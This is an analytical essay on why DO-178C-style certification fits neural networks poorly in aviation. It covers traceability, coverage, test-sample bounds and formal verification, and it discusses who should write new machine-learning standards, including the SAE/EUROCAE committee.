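DO-178C expects developers to refine high-level requirements into low-level ones, write code from those, and link each step to the next. A camera system that finds the runway during an approach might have a high-level requirement to detect the runway from a stated distance, in daylight and clear air. That requirement is easy to write, but developers can't refine it into low-level ones because nobody can describe in words every way a runway may look through a given camera in every kind of light. As Vidot and colleagues put it, engineers instead collect millions of images, "betting" that the data will complete the requirements.

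Delseny and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. Changing the requirement to "person" includes them, but then somebody has to define a person in terms of pixels. Ordinary requirements contain vague words too, but a programmer can ask what they mean. If the training images include no wheelchair users, the network's response to one is largely a matter of luck. Delseny and colleagues concluded that the dataset is part of the specification and has to be as correct, complete and consistent as written requirements. On that view, a mislabelled image is a faulty requirement, and reviewers would have to find it among perhaps a million other images.

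Traceability fails at the next step. In the cockpit warning that sounds after 20 disagreements between two sensors, a reviewer can trace the number 20 in the code to a requirement. But a network may contain millions of weights, and training sets them all together. Durand and colleagues add that different subsets of the weights become active for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of a single weight on the result. They suggest tracing the training data to the requirements instead, which is feasible but shows only what went into the training.

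The loss of traceability also disables DO-178C's main defence against unintended behaviour, which is to search for code that doesn't trace to any requirement. No weight in a network traces to a requirement, so the search can't distinguish harmful weights from useful ones. Delseny and colleagues mention a well-known classifier for telling wolves from huskies that relied on snow in the background. Its code would have looked the same if the classifier had relied on the animals.

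Developers might treat a neural network's weights as a configuration file under DO-178C, but they would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a small table, but Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) judged it impossible for a large network and rejected the approach in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*.

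### What code coverage misses

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, fails in a different way, because a network passes too easily. The program that runs a trained network is short. Most networks of this kind use ReLU units (rectified linear units), which turn a negative total into zero and pass a positive total on unchanged. In outline, the program does the following:

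1. Go through the layers in order, taking the outputs of the previous layer as inputs.
2. For each unit in the layer, start from a constant and add each input multiplied by its weight.
3. If the total is below zero, set it to zero.

Apart from the loops, the program contains one decision, in step 3, which has a single condition. An input that makes one unit's total negative and another's positive produces both outcomes of the decision and runs every statement. The same input covers the loop conditions, because each loop repeats and then ends. One test can therefore achieve statement coverage, decision coverage and even the MC/DC that level A requires. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen test input covered 100% of a network's code.

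A neural network can have too many distinct behaviors to test each one. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on (positive) or off (zero), so a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. In each pattern, the output is a different weighted sum of the inputs, much as each path through an ordinary program has its own calculation. Testing all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

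The figure is an upper limit, and some networks stay far below it. A single layer of 100 units with only five inputs can produce at most about 79 million patterns. But a network that takes in an image has thousands of inputs and usually many more than 100 units.

Coverage works for ordinary code because programmers tend to write a separate branch for each case, so an untested branch points to an untested case. In a neural network, the trained weights determine how different cases are handled, and the same kind of test would still give full coverage if someone replaced those weights with random ones.

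Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of units that the tests have switched on at least once. Delseny and colleagues report the argument that it is more useful than code coverage. That is true, but code coverage is of little use for neural networks. In a network of 100 units, a few dozen images might switch on every unit while producing only a few dozen of the possible patterns. No one knows what neuron coverage score would justify level A or level C.

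### How many test images are enough

If testers can't go through the patterns, they can still take a sample of inputs and count the errors. Let E be the network's true error rate in operation and Ê the rate measured on n test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by more than a margin ε:

P(|Ê − E| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for n gives the number of images needed:

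n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong (δ = 0.001), ln(2/δ) is about 7.6 and n is about 38,000. A company could collect that many, but a margin 100 times smaller (ε = 0.0001) requires 10,000 times as many, or about 380 million.

Hoeffding's formula is cautious because it has to hold for any error rate. If the network makes no errors, about 69,000 test images are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the true rate is below 0.0001. The size of the network doesn't matter, provided that the test images played no part in training. Guarantees based on the training data need far more data. For a network of realistic complexity, Delseny and colleagues calculate that a margin of 0.00001 would take around 10¹⁵ training examples, whereas Hoeffding's formula gives 38 billion separate test images for the same margin.

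Safety engineers also need a failure rate per hour, which an error rate per image does not provide. The Toulouse group gives the example of a car's camera that misses one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, where the car might meet one obstacle a minute, the camera would miss 0.06 obstacles an hour, or about one every 17 hours. On country roads with one obstacle an hour, the same network would miss one every 1,000 hours, a failure rate 60 times lower.

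All these calculations assume that the test images are independent of each other. Video cameras commonly record 30 frames a second, so 38,000 frames could come from 21 minutes of a single flight, and those frames would be nearly worthless as evidence. The calculations also assume that the developers freeze the network before they see the results. If they study the failures, retrain and test again on the same images, those images have in effect become training data. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team keep a "certification set" that the developers never see.

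The hardest assumption to justify is that the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will see in service. Suppose a runway detector fails on 0.1% of ordinary images but on half of those taken facing a low sun. If 2% of real approaches face a low sun, and every approach produces the same number of images, the true error rate is about 1.1%. If the test set contains no low-sun images, the measured rate is 0.1%, and adding another 380 million images of the same kind would only make the testers more confident in that incorrect rate.

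The assumption is hard to check because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The problem is easier for some tasks. They describe a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms that all show the same part of the body under controlled conditions, so most of the variation comes from known factors such as age. There is no such list of factors for images from a camera pointed at the open world.

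Researchers built new test sets for two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The best available networks lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet one. The researchers suspected that small differences in how people had labelled the images caused the drop. Since accuracy can change by ten points even on a carefully replicated test set, a claim that test results match performance in operation to within a hundredth of a point needs very strong evidence.

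Ordinary software testing depends on the same assumption, but DO-178C relies on it much less because most of the confidence comes from reviews, traceability and coverage. Those sources are weak or missing for a neural network, so the test data must provide more of the confidence than the DO-178 committees ever required.

### What can be proved about a network

A mathematical proof, which DO-178C's formal methods supplement already accepts for ordinary code, would avoid sampling altogether.

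Engineers can prove some properties of a network by passing ranges of values through it instead of single values. For example, a tiny network might have one input x, between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units that compute x and 1 − x. The output is their sum, which is always 1. If engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, they can first calculate that each unit lies between 0 and 1. This shows only that the output lies between 0 and 2, so the proof fails although the property is true. If the tool splits the input range into a lower and an upper half, one unit is at most 0.5 in each half and the other is at most 1. The output is then at most 1.5, and the proof succeeds.

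Such a method never approves a false property, but it may need a lot of splitting to prove a true one. In the worst case, the work can double with every additional unit, so the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns also limit proof.

Reluplex, an early and influential tool, extends a classic algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints to handle ReLU units. It either proves that a network has a property or finds an input that violates it. Its best-known application was an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The existing version used 2 gigabytes of tables, which a set of networks could replace with 3 megabytes. Delseny and colleagues report that Reluplex verified properties of the networks, such as that they give no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. A certification authority would want this kind of guarantee, which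 testing could not establish for every input.

In 2021 such results were limited to small networks. Urban and Miné called research on formal methods for machine learning "extremely limited" compared with the methods aviation already used for conventional software. Most of the research dealt with the trained network and neglected training and data preparation. They also argued that tools for critical software must account for rounding in computer arithmetic, because a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the rounded numbers used on the aircraft.

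In 2023, Durand and colleagues still described formal verifiers as slow and limited to small, simple networks, which was rather harsh even then. Researchers have held an annual competition for these tools since 2020. By 2025, the leading verifiers, which combine range methods with systematic splitting and run on graphics processors, could prove some properties of networks with millions of weights.

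Even with faster verification, engineers still have to work out what to prove. The inputs to ACAS Xu are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, so engineers can write down what should happen. For a camera, they would need a formula that separates images containing a runway from all others, and they use a network because they have no such formula. They can prove that the answer for a particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, which is useful against sensor noise. But each proof covers only one chosen image and small variations of it, so engineers still have to show that the chosen images represent real operation, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

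### Seven challenges and an official list of gaps

The Toulouse group's March 2021 white paper is the fullest account of these difficulties from the period, and it also took a position on who should write the new practices. The group first looked for technology that aviation had already certified despite similar problems.

One possible precedent was the Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements and, like a neural network, depends on statistics and data. Regulators accept it in satellite navigation under a standard written only for that function, and that standard relies on precise models of the errors in satellite signals. Following this precedent would mean writing a new standard for every use of machine learning. Another possible precedent was the commercial processor, which is too complicated for an aircraft maker to inspect fully. Regulators accept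 processors partly because millions of copies have run for years in other products and the makers publish the faults found, but a network trained to find runways has no such history.

The group then sorted the open problems into seven challenges containing about 30 questions. The table gives the question that seems hardest in each challenge.

| Challenge | Hardest question |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | How can engineers turn an error rate on a dataset into a failure rate in operation? |
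| Resilience | How can a system tell that its network has met an input it can't handle? |
| Specifiability | How can developers find behaviour that training has added, and decide whether to accept it? |
| Data quality and representativeness | How can anyone prove that a dataset represents the operational design domain? |
| Explainability | How much explanation does certification need? |
| Robustness | When are two images similar enough that the network should give the same answer? |
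| Verifiability | When can testers stop? |

DO-178C treats every known error as something to correct or justify, and does not provide for an acceptable error rate in software. Neural networks do not fit this approach because some errors are a normal result of training. A network that passes its test with 99% accuracy is still expected to be wrong on one image in 100. This is a better reason than the one Delseny and colleagues give, which is that machine learning is random by nature and existing software standards deal only with systematic errors. Their argument is not quite convincing for a frozen network, which makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input, just as an ordinary program does.

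Resilience matters most when that error rate is far above what the aircraft can tolerate. The group observes that more careful engineering of the network's software achieves little in this case, and something else in the system has to catch the errors. Aircraft designers would normally add a second, different device. But companies tend to use networks for tasks that no conventional program does well, so the second device is likely to be another network, and nobody had a good way to measure how different two networks are. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs were also unreliable. Some detectors were built to recognise the training data but rated images from outside it as highly probable.

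Robustness became a concern in 2014, when researchers found that adding noise too faint for people to see could make a network classify a picture as an ostrich. Hundreds of papers on attacks and defences followed each year, and according to the Toulouse group, new attacks broke each published defence within weeks. Durand and colleagues argue that a deliberate attack may be unlikely on an approach to an airport, but small natural changes could have similar effects.

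The experts disagreed most about explainability. The Toulouse group thinks the kind of explanation required depends on who needs it. An accident investigator may need to know why the network failed and in what other conditions it would fail. A pilot who has to take over within seconds needs to know what the system has detected, and a full account of its reasoning could do harm by slowing the pilot's reaction. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, consider explanations of the inner layers unnecessary for certification and would treat the network as a black box, judging its performance. Applicants for certification have an obvious interest in this approach, but it also has a precedent in how regulators accept processors. However, it makes the case for certification depend entirely on the test data, and the Toulouse group couldn't even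 agree on whether the training data must also be representative or only the test data.

A month later, an official joint committee on machine learning, which SAE and EUROCAE had set up in 2019, reached a similar conclusion. On 30 April 2021 it issued a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988 and, in Europe, ER-022. The analysis reviews the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and whole systems, assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine learning development, and outlines what a new standard would need. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, it identifies gaps and possible remedies but doesn't go through the standards objective by objective.

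Some of the Toulouse group also sat on the EUROCAE side of the committee, so the two documents do not independently confirm each other. Still, through the committee's report, the bodies responsible for aviation's standards documented the mismatch, and the committee went on to draft a new standard.

### The case for using the existing standards at level D

Dmitriev and colleagues accept that the mismatch exists but argue that it doesn't prevent certification at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. They didn't want to wait for a new standard, which could take many years. Their workflow has four steps:

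1. Engineers write the requirements for the network in ordinary text.
2. They train the network as part of designing the overall system, before the software process begins, and freeze it.
3. They hand it to the software team as a design model that takes the place of low-level requirements. DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, contains a similar arrangement.
4. Programmers turn the model into code and test the code against the written requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs.

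At level D, DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so developers don't have to trace a neural network's weights to them. It also doesn't require structural coverage, which is meaningless for a neural network. The argument that a network can meet the standard at this level is sound, but it works because the standard requires so little, and it would apply equally to any other program that nobody understands.

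The same researchers, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, tried it out on a hypothetical product in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. Their network finds airport signs in camera images so that a computer can read them aloud to a taxiing pilot. The pilot can still see the signs, so a failure would be minor. They used 500 images from a flight simulator, about 30% for testing, and about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network was required to detect 95% of signs and scored above 99% on the combined test images. They concluded that the project could satisfy all 11 development and verification objectives for level D, setting aside a few that are no different for ordinary software.

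The evidence behind this result is thin. Even a perfect score on 50 real images would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 94%, which is short of the required 95%. The team also examined failures on the simulated test images and retrained several times, so the score on those images is likely to be too high. The score measures only the share of actual signs that the network found, so false detections don't lower it. The researchers say they wanted to demonstrate a concept, not to test exhaustively. But the level D objectives didn't require them to do more, since reviewers need only confirm that tests exist for each requirement.

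In the later study *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues considered a version that can brake the aircraft before it crosses a line without permission. The classifier in this version needs a higher level, C, where low-level requirements and statement coverage do count. They ran two networks side by side, with different designs, programming languages, developers and flight simulators. A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if the second gives the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Under aviation's rules for such architectures, each network needs only level D. Of the 23 additional objectives they analysed, they met 14 directly and 4 by testing the model instead of the finished code. They justified the other 5, including traceability and statement coverage, by pointing to the second network and the monitor.

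They also wrote requirements for the data, which is an advance on collecting whatever is available. The images had to cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways position, which makes 1,296 combinations. The first network's dataset had 500 images, so at least 796 combinations had none. Some combinations hardly matter, such as snow in San Diego, but others do, such as fog at dusk in Boston. The listed distances run from 10 to 16 metres, although the original requirement was to recognise signs up to 75 metres away.

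The larger doubt is whether the two networks fail independently. The researchers measured how closely the networks' answers overlapped, but this doesn't measure how often both are wrong about the same image. The experiment with 27 versions of one program had shown that separate teams make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and a sign half hidden by snow is difficult for any network. If both networks miss it, their answers agree, the monitor detects no fault, and the aircraft doesn't brake. The researchers left the version for fully autonomous taxiing, which would need level A or B, to future work.

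## 2021: the case for certification that grows from within machine learning

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel worked within DO-178C, at the levels with the least demanding requirements for a network. The Toulouse group believed that machine learning needed its own certification practices, and its white paper of March 2021, about 100 pages long, includes a one-paragraph argument about where they should come from. The argument matters because it uses the history of the older standards to advise on who should write the new ones.

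### The argument and its hidden assumptions

Delseny and colleagues reason in three steps:

1. Engineers, regulators and subject matter experts wrote standards such as DO-178C, EN 50128 and ISO 26262 carefully, incrementally and by consensus.
2. The same approach must apply to machine learning.
3. New practices must therefore be "endogenous", meaning that they take root in machine learning and have the support of data scientists, software engineers and system engineers.

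To help with this, they want experts from aviation, rail and the car industry to share what they know, so that everyone understands the demands of certification and the limits of the technique.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions that the group doesn't state. The first is that the old standards worked because they were developed carefully and by consensus. If they worked for some other reason, such as regulators' power to refuse a certificate, the same process might not succeed again. The second is that machine learning is similar enough to earlier software for that process to work.

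The group also omits regulators from the people it names as supporting the new practices, though it includes them among the makers of the old standards. This may be loose wording. Elsewhere the group describes aviation certification as layers, with regulators' safety objectives at the top and industry standards that the authorities recognise underneath, and it never proposes removing the top layer.

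Even so, the history does not fully support the word "endogenous." DO-178B grew out of aviation rather than computer science. Most members of its committee built or certified aircraft equipment, and very few came from universities. It is a good precedent for practices developed within aviation with regulators taking part, but a much weaker one for practices developed within machine learning.

### The people behind it

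The white paper lists 28 contributors. Eleven worked for aerospace companies (Airbus, Thales, Safran, Apsys and Scalian), three for the car industry (Continental and Renault) and two for the railway company SNCF. Six came from the French defence procurement agency, DGA, which supplied more contributors than any company. The other six worked at two research institutes, ONERA and the group's host, IRT Saint Exupéry.

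Academic mathematicians and computer scientists from Toulouse laboratories took an active part in the meetings. The group thanks them by name, but the list of contributors includes nobody from a university. Guillaume Soudain of EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, was one of 16 reviewers of the second version, but no one from EASA was an author. The paper states that the reviewers and their employers bear no responsibility for its content.

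The group thought its main advantage over similar projects was that its researchers and certification specialists worked closely together. That seems fair, since a mathematician who hears every month what a certifier needs is more likely to work on it. But most of the contributors worked for companies that would have to follow any new rules, or for an agency that buys those companies' products. In practice, certification "from within" machine learning meant certification developed by the industries that wanted to use it, with advice from researchers who study it.

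### Why engineers followed the old standards

The old standards may have succeeded more because regulators demanded them than because of how committees wrote them. DO-178 became the normal route to approval because the FAA recognized it. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) interviewed experts from other sectors for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) and found a similar pattern. In aerospace, nuclear safety, food safety and medical devices, regulators impose "hard requirements", and companies need certification to show that they comply.

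CDEI adds that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where rules come from the top down. This is a correlation, and aviation has many other safeguards that could explain its low accident rate. CDEI was also mainly interested in certifying the people who assess AI, rather than AI products.

Delseny and colleagues give an example of regulators creating a demand for certification practices before the field had them. In June 2020 the United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. It covered speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. Delseny and colleagues comment that the regulation made the need for dependable machine learning "concrete".

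Demand from regulators cannot be the whole explanation, though. The FAA also recognised DO-178A, but its approval didn't make the text clear, and projects failed over disputes about its meaning until people who had struggled with it wrote a clearer edition. ISO 26262 spread because carmakers put it in their contracts, with little pressure from regulators.

Nobody has shown that the standards themselves make software safe, so the Toulouse group can't claim that consensus produced safety. It can make the weaker claim that people who know the work tend to write rules that others can follow. Nobody has measured the effect of rules that a legislature writes alone either, so the lack of evidence doesn't favor that alternative.

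### Whether machine learning is similar enough

The white paper contains the best evidence against the assumption that machine learning resembles earlier software. Besides the Kalman filter and the commercial processor, the group examined the estimation of worst-case execution times, a third certified practice that raises similar problems.

A flight control program has to finish each calculation before the next one is due, so engineers need to know the longest time a calculation can take. They can't work this out exactly on a modern processor, and one method is to time many runs and estimate the maximum statistically. The engineers also analyse the hardware and the program, so they have reasons to expect a certain range of times before they measure anything. This makes the method different from testing a neural network on a sample of images, although both rely on samples. Delseny and colleagues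 concluded that this practice, like the other two, would not transfer easily to machine learning.

They also struggled to trace mistakes in the development of a network to their effects on safety. In one of their examples, a developer sets every weight to zero before training, which typically leaves the units in a layer unable to learn different things. That mistake is easy to recognise, but for the process as a whole they found the task "intractable in practice" because training is so opaque and complex. They settled for asking how each choice affects intermediate properties such as robustness. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to write another DO-178, because a standard that governs the development process relies on somebody knowing which mistakes in that process lead to dangerous products.

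The best reply is that machine learning doesn't have to resemble earlier software for the same way of writing rules to work. Software was very different from a gyroscope, and the first DO-178 committee still produced a document within two years. On this view, the method depends on having a group of people who understand the technology and can agree on good practice.

Consensus standards also need the technology to stay stable while a committee writes them. DO-178C took about six years. A committee that started in January 2015 and worked at the same pace would have finished in 2021. Most of the research on certifying machine learning in that period appeared in 2019 and 2020, so the committee would have written much of its text before the research it needed was available.

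The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, considered this problem in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). They found that committees can usually update standards faster than governments can update regulations, but that neither is particularly quick, especially when countries have to agree. They suggest guidance documents and supervised trials as stopgaps.

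Committees can also write rules that stay relevant for a long time. CDEI describes a tension between robustness and flexibility in certification, and says that the more detailed a certification is, the sooner it may expire. An objective such as "show that the test images cover the operational design domain" would still apply if developers switched to another type of network, whereas a requirement to reach 95% neuron coverage might be obsolete before the committee approved it. However, an official has to decide what satisfies a broad objective, as happened with DO-178A.

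### What researchers had supplied by 2020

Certification practices can develop within machine learning only if the field already has work they can build on. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) looked for such work in the research literature in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*. They searched seven academic databases for papers published between January 2015 and September 2020, with an emphasis on transport. The searches returned 13,464 results, which the team reduced to 217 by removing duplicates, screening the papers and scoring their quality.

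Only 14 of the 217 papers propose a way to certify a whole system. The others each deal with a single difficulty, such as robustness or explainability, usually in isolation. Tambon and colleagues found almost no practical case studies among those 14, and no complete process that a company could follow.

Bias in the count could make the field look worse than it was, because the team excluded position papers, research proposals and workshop papers, where one might expect to find early ideas for a standard. But the team also included any general technique that might help with certification, even if nobody had tried it on a vehicle, so a stricter definition would have left fewer papers.

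The 14 proposals also came less from machine learning than the word "endogenous" suggests. Most start from established ideas in safety engineering. Some adapt assurance cases or ISO 26262. Others surround the network with a conventional monitor that takes over when something goes wrong, and one paper argues that only this recovery system would then need certification. This approach works only if the monitor is easier to certify than the network. A monitor for a runway detector would have to identify when the detector has missed the runway, which may be as hard as finding the runway.

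#### The wrong data for the job

Only about a fifth of the datasets in these papers relate to aviation or driving. The most common are standard image-recognition collections, including MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. MNIST is useful for research because training takes little time, anyone can see whether an answer is right, and teams can compare results. But a method that works on these small grey images may fail on images from a cockpit camera, which have millions of coloured pixels.

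The detection of unfamiliar inputs illustrates the gap. Researchers typically train a network on MNIST and then test whether a detector can tell those digits from images in a different dataset, such as notMNIST. The scores let them rank detectors. A certifier needs to know how often the detector will fail in service to flag an input the network can't handle, and a ranking doesn't provide that figure.

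The required figure would also be hard to meet. Suppose a camera receives such an input once in 100 flight hours and the detector misses one in 100 of them. On average, one will get past the detector every 10,000 hours, and if each miss could cause a catastrophe, that is 100,000 times more often than the FAA's limit allows. A detector that catches 99% of unfamiliar inputs could therefore be an excellent research result but inadequate as the only protection.

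Delseny and colleagues recognised the problem of incentives. They wrote that research should move from putting performance first to putting properties first, so that developers would choose a network for what they can guarantee about it and not only for its score. A researcher whose career depends on beating the best published score has little reason to make that change.

Tambon and colleagues blame part of the gap on a lack of contact between universities and companies. About 60% of the papers came from universities alone and 32% from universities and companies together. Companies have the realistic data and know what certification requires. Tambon and colleagues recommend more collaboration and name DEEL, the project behind the white paper, as a model. DEEL's Canadian branch and its industrial partners funded the review and have an interest in this recommendation, but the figures on datasets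 and case studies support it.

Tambon and colleagues also question their review's own goal. They think it more realistic, in the short term, to adapt methods to one industrial partner at a time than to develop a uniform standard. That was probably true in 2021, and it means the field had promising methods but no shared practice on which to base a consensus.

### Commercial interest and the habit of investigating accidents

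Developers gain from weak rules, even if they believe that stricter ones are unnecessary. CDEI warns of a "race to the bottom", in which low-quality certificates make good ones less credible and lead people to trust untrustworthy systems.

Rivalry among members partly protected DO-178B against this, but it is a weaker safeguard when every member has the same problem. If no company can prove that its images represent real flights, all of them benefit from a standard that doesn't require it. The best protection is then someone who loses nothing when a product is late, such as a regulator with the power to reject the standard. The list of supporters in the endogenous argument includes no such person.

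Another objection is that machine learning research has little tradition of investigating individual failures. Aviation investigators can spend a year on one crash and publish every contributing factor, and manufacturers and regulators then change designs and rules. Machine learning researchers usually report failures as a percentage, so a pedestrian the network missed lowers the score by a tiny fraction, and nobody has to explain the miss.

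In 2025 the National Academies were still recommending that operators report crashes and near misses in which a system misread its surroundings. An independent, publicly funded body would analyse the reports, much as in civil aviation, and manufacturers would have to correct systems already in service. Delseny and colleagues list how to explain accidents among their open questions. If the network is frozen and investigators have the recorded input, they can reproduce the error. But they may not be able to say why it happened or which other inputs would cause it, and in that case they can't tell the manufacturer exactly what to fix.

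This objection is much stronger against university researchers than against the Toulouse group. Airbus, Safran and SNCF have dealt with accident investigations for decades. Their engineers could bring that practice into machine learning, but it would then come from outside the field.

### Rival models

#### Certification for what buyers cannot see

Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, argue that policymakers have been copying the wrong kind of standard. Many early efforts centred on bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose networking standards need little outside enforcement. Laptop makers follow the Wi-Fi standard, for example, because a laptop that departs from it can't connect. A company that collects its training data badly faces no such penalty, because the finished model still runs.

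How data was collected is what economists call a credence property, a quality that buyers can't check even after using the product. Sustainability is another. Nobody can tell from a plank how the loggers treated the forest, so a certifier has to follow the timber along the supply chain. Matus and Veale recommend building on certification systems of this kind.

Their criticism doesn't apply directly to DO-178, which never depended on the need to connect to a network. But their diagnosis fits aviation safety very well. A passenger can't observe a failure rate of one in a billion, and an airline could operate a dangerously unreliable display for years before discovering the fault. This helps explain why airworthiness has never been left to customers.

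The sustainability model has limits as a remedy. CDEI reports that some sustainability schemes had little effect because consumers did not recognise them, and few passengers will choose a flight based on whether its runway detector is certified. The model seems most useful for training data. If a subcontractor collects the images and another company labels them, the aircraft maker needs something like the timber certifier's paper trail to know what it has bought.

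#### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the most hostile case against leaving safety to developers. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", their term for keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its content with something weaker.

Their main example is the safety case. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers write a safety case to show that a system stays below that threshold. Khlaaf and West criticise Google DeepMind for a framework in which the safety case helps set the threshold. The system's developers would then also decide how safe it has to be.

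They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. He held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with calculating the risk, and that public institutions decide whether to accept it.

Khlaaf and West write about large general-purpose models in military use, which are very different from a frozen network that detects runways. The Toulouse group accepted aviation's limit of one in a billion rather than trying to lower it, and explained at length why networks have trouble meeting it. Khlaaf and West also make the history sound more democratic than it was, at least for aviation, where that limit appears in an FAA circular, not a statute.

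Their distinction still exposes a weakness in the endogenous argument, because whoever decides how much evidence is enough also decides, in effect, how much risk to accept. A committee might accept 69,000 test images without an error as enough evidence for a level A runway detector, although that result is far from showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours. This would make the limit much looser in practice without officially changing it.

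The DO-178 committees did something similar when they prescribed a development process instead of a failure rate. Their decision differs from the practice that Khlaaf and West condemn mainly because regulators took part and accepted the result. This is a good reason to care that Delseny and colleagues left regulators off their list.

#### Joining two research cultures

The National Academies put more weight on whether machine learning and safety engineering understand each other than on which is in charge. They describe the two as communities with different scientific methods, norms and attitudes to regulation. The Academies recommend joint conferences, courses that teach safety engineering to machine learning students, and training for officials so that governments can judge what companies tell them.

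Tambon and colleagues' findings suggest that this diagnosis is right. A researcher who had been through a certification audit would probably not offer a detector's score on notMNIST as evidence of safety. But education is slow, since today's students may need ten years to reach a standards committee, and better understanding doesn't remove a company's interest in easy rules. The National Academies seem to accept this, because they also want manufacturers to demonstrate safety before a system is widely used.

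### Public goals and consensus methods

A mixed position holds up best against these objections. Legislators and regulators set the goal and keep the power to refuse a product, while a committee of engineers, researchers and regulators works out the means by consensus. The National Academies describe such a balance, with binding regulations for essential requirements and voluntary standards for detailed requirements and test methods. CDEI praises aviation's performance-based requirements, which specify what companies must achieve but not how. The EU's AI Act follows a similar pattern.

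| | Growth from within | Imposition from outside | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk | Practitioners, at least in effect | Legislature or regulator | Legislature or regulator |
| Who decides what evidence to collect | Practitioners | Legislature or regulator | A committee of practitioners and regulators |
| Who can refuse a product | Mainly customers | Regulator | Regulator |
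| Main danger | Rules that suit developers | Demands that nobody can meet | Methods that don't achieve the goal |

For a runway detector, the regulator would require that missed runways lead to a catastrophe no more than once in a billion flight hours. The committee would decide how to sample the weather, how many images to test and what kind of monitor to add. The regulator would then decide whether a system built this way meets the requirement.

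Certification needs both goals and methods for assessing whether a model meets them. Trail of Bits, a security company, told a US government agency that without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds, accountability can only mean checking developers against claims already specified. If the developer specifies the claims, it can choose ones that are easy to prove. Goals without methods are no better, and *AI Assessment in Practice*, which describes a certification scheme drawn from 38 documents, notes that regulations and technical standards still lack clear instructions on how to assess a model.

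The mixed model is also close to what aviation already had, so the Toulouse group could reasonably say it had this in mind all along. The model is weakest where its two halves meet. When nobody can demonstrate that a network meets the goal, the regulator has to refuse the product, relax the goal openly or accept methods that fall short of it. The last choice is the most tempting because nobody has to announce it. To resist it, the regulator needs staff who understand machine learning well enough to see the shortfall.

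### Four tests for what came next

Several groups in industry committees and at regulators were already writing rules when the white paper appeared. Their results can be judged by four tests that don't depend on either side being right.

- Speed: did a usable text exist by the time companies had products to certify? Five years would be slow for machine learning but normal for aviation.
- Technical quality: would the rules catch the failures that engineers already know about, such as a test set without a single image taken facing a low sun? Two assessors with the same evidence should also reach the same answer.
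- Independence from commercial interest: could people with nothing to sell change the text or reject it? A useful sign is whether the members accepted anything that costs them money, as they did with MC/DC.
- Actual use: has an authority approved a product on the basis of the document, and at what assurance level? Publication alone doesn't count, and approval of a level D sign reader would say little about a level A landing system.

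## 2019 to 2026: the SAE and EUROCAE committee drafts a machine learning standard

When the Toulouse white paper appeared in March 2021, aviation's standards bodies had been working on the same problem for more than a year and a half. SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's Working Group 114 (WG-114) meet as one committee and are writing one text, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The text was still a draft in early December 2026, but if regulators accept it, it will do for trained models what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

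### The committee

SAE International (2019) announced G-34 in June 2019, at the time of the Paris Airshow, and the joint committee first met at the end of August. By February 2021 it had more than 500 members, according to *EUROCAE WG114*, a set of slides by three of the committee's leaders (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021). Members came from airlines, research, and makers of aircraft, drones, engines and components. NASA and the aviation authorities of the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil also took part. Far fewer people attend the meetings; for example, the 24th plenary, in Brazil in December 2023, had about 40 people in the room on average and more than 100 online (SAE Update, 2024).

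People from industry hold the leading posts. Mark Roboff, an aviation software executive, chaired the SAE committee in 2020 and still led it in May 2023, according to The Air Current (2023). EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as the European group's current chairs, and the secretary works for an equipment supplier. By contrast, a British regulator chaired the European half of the DO-178B committee.

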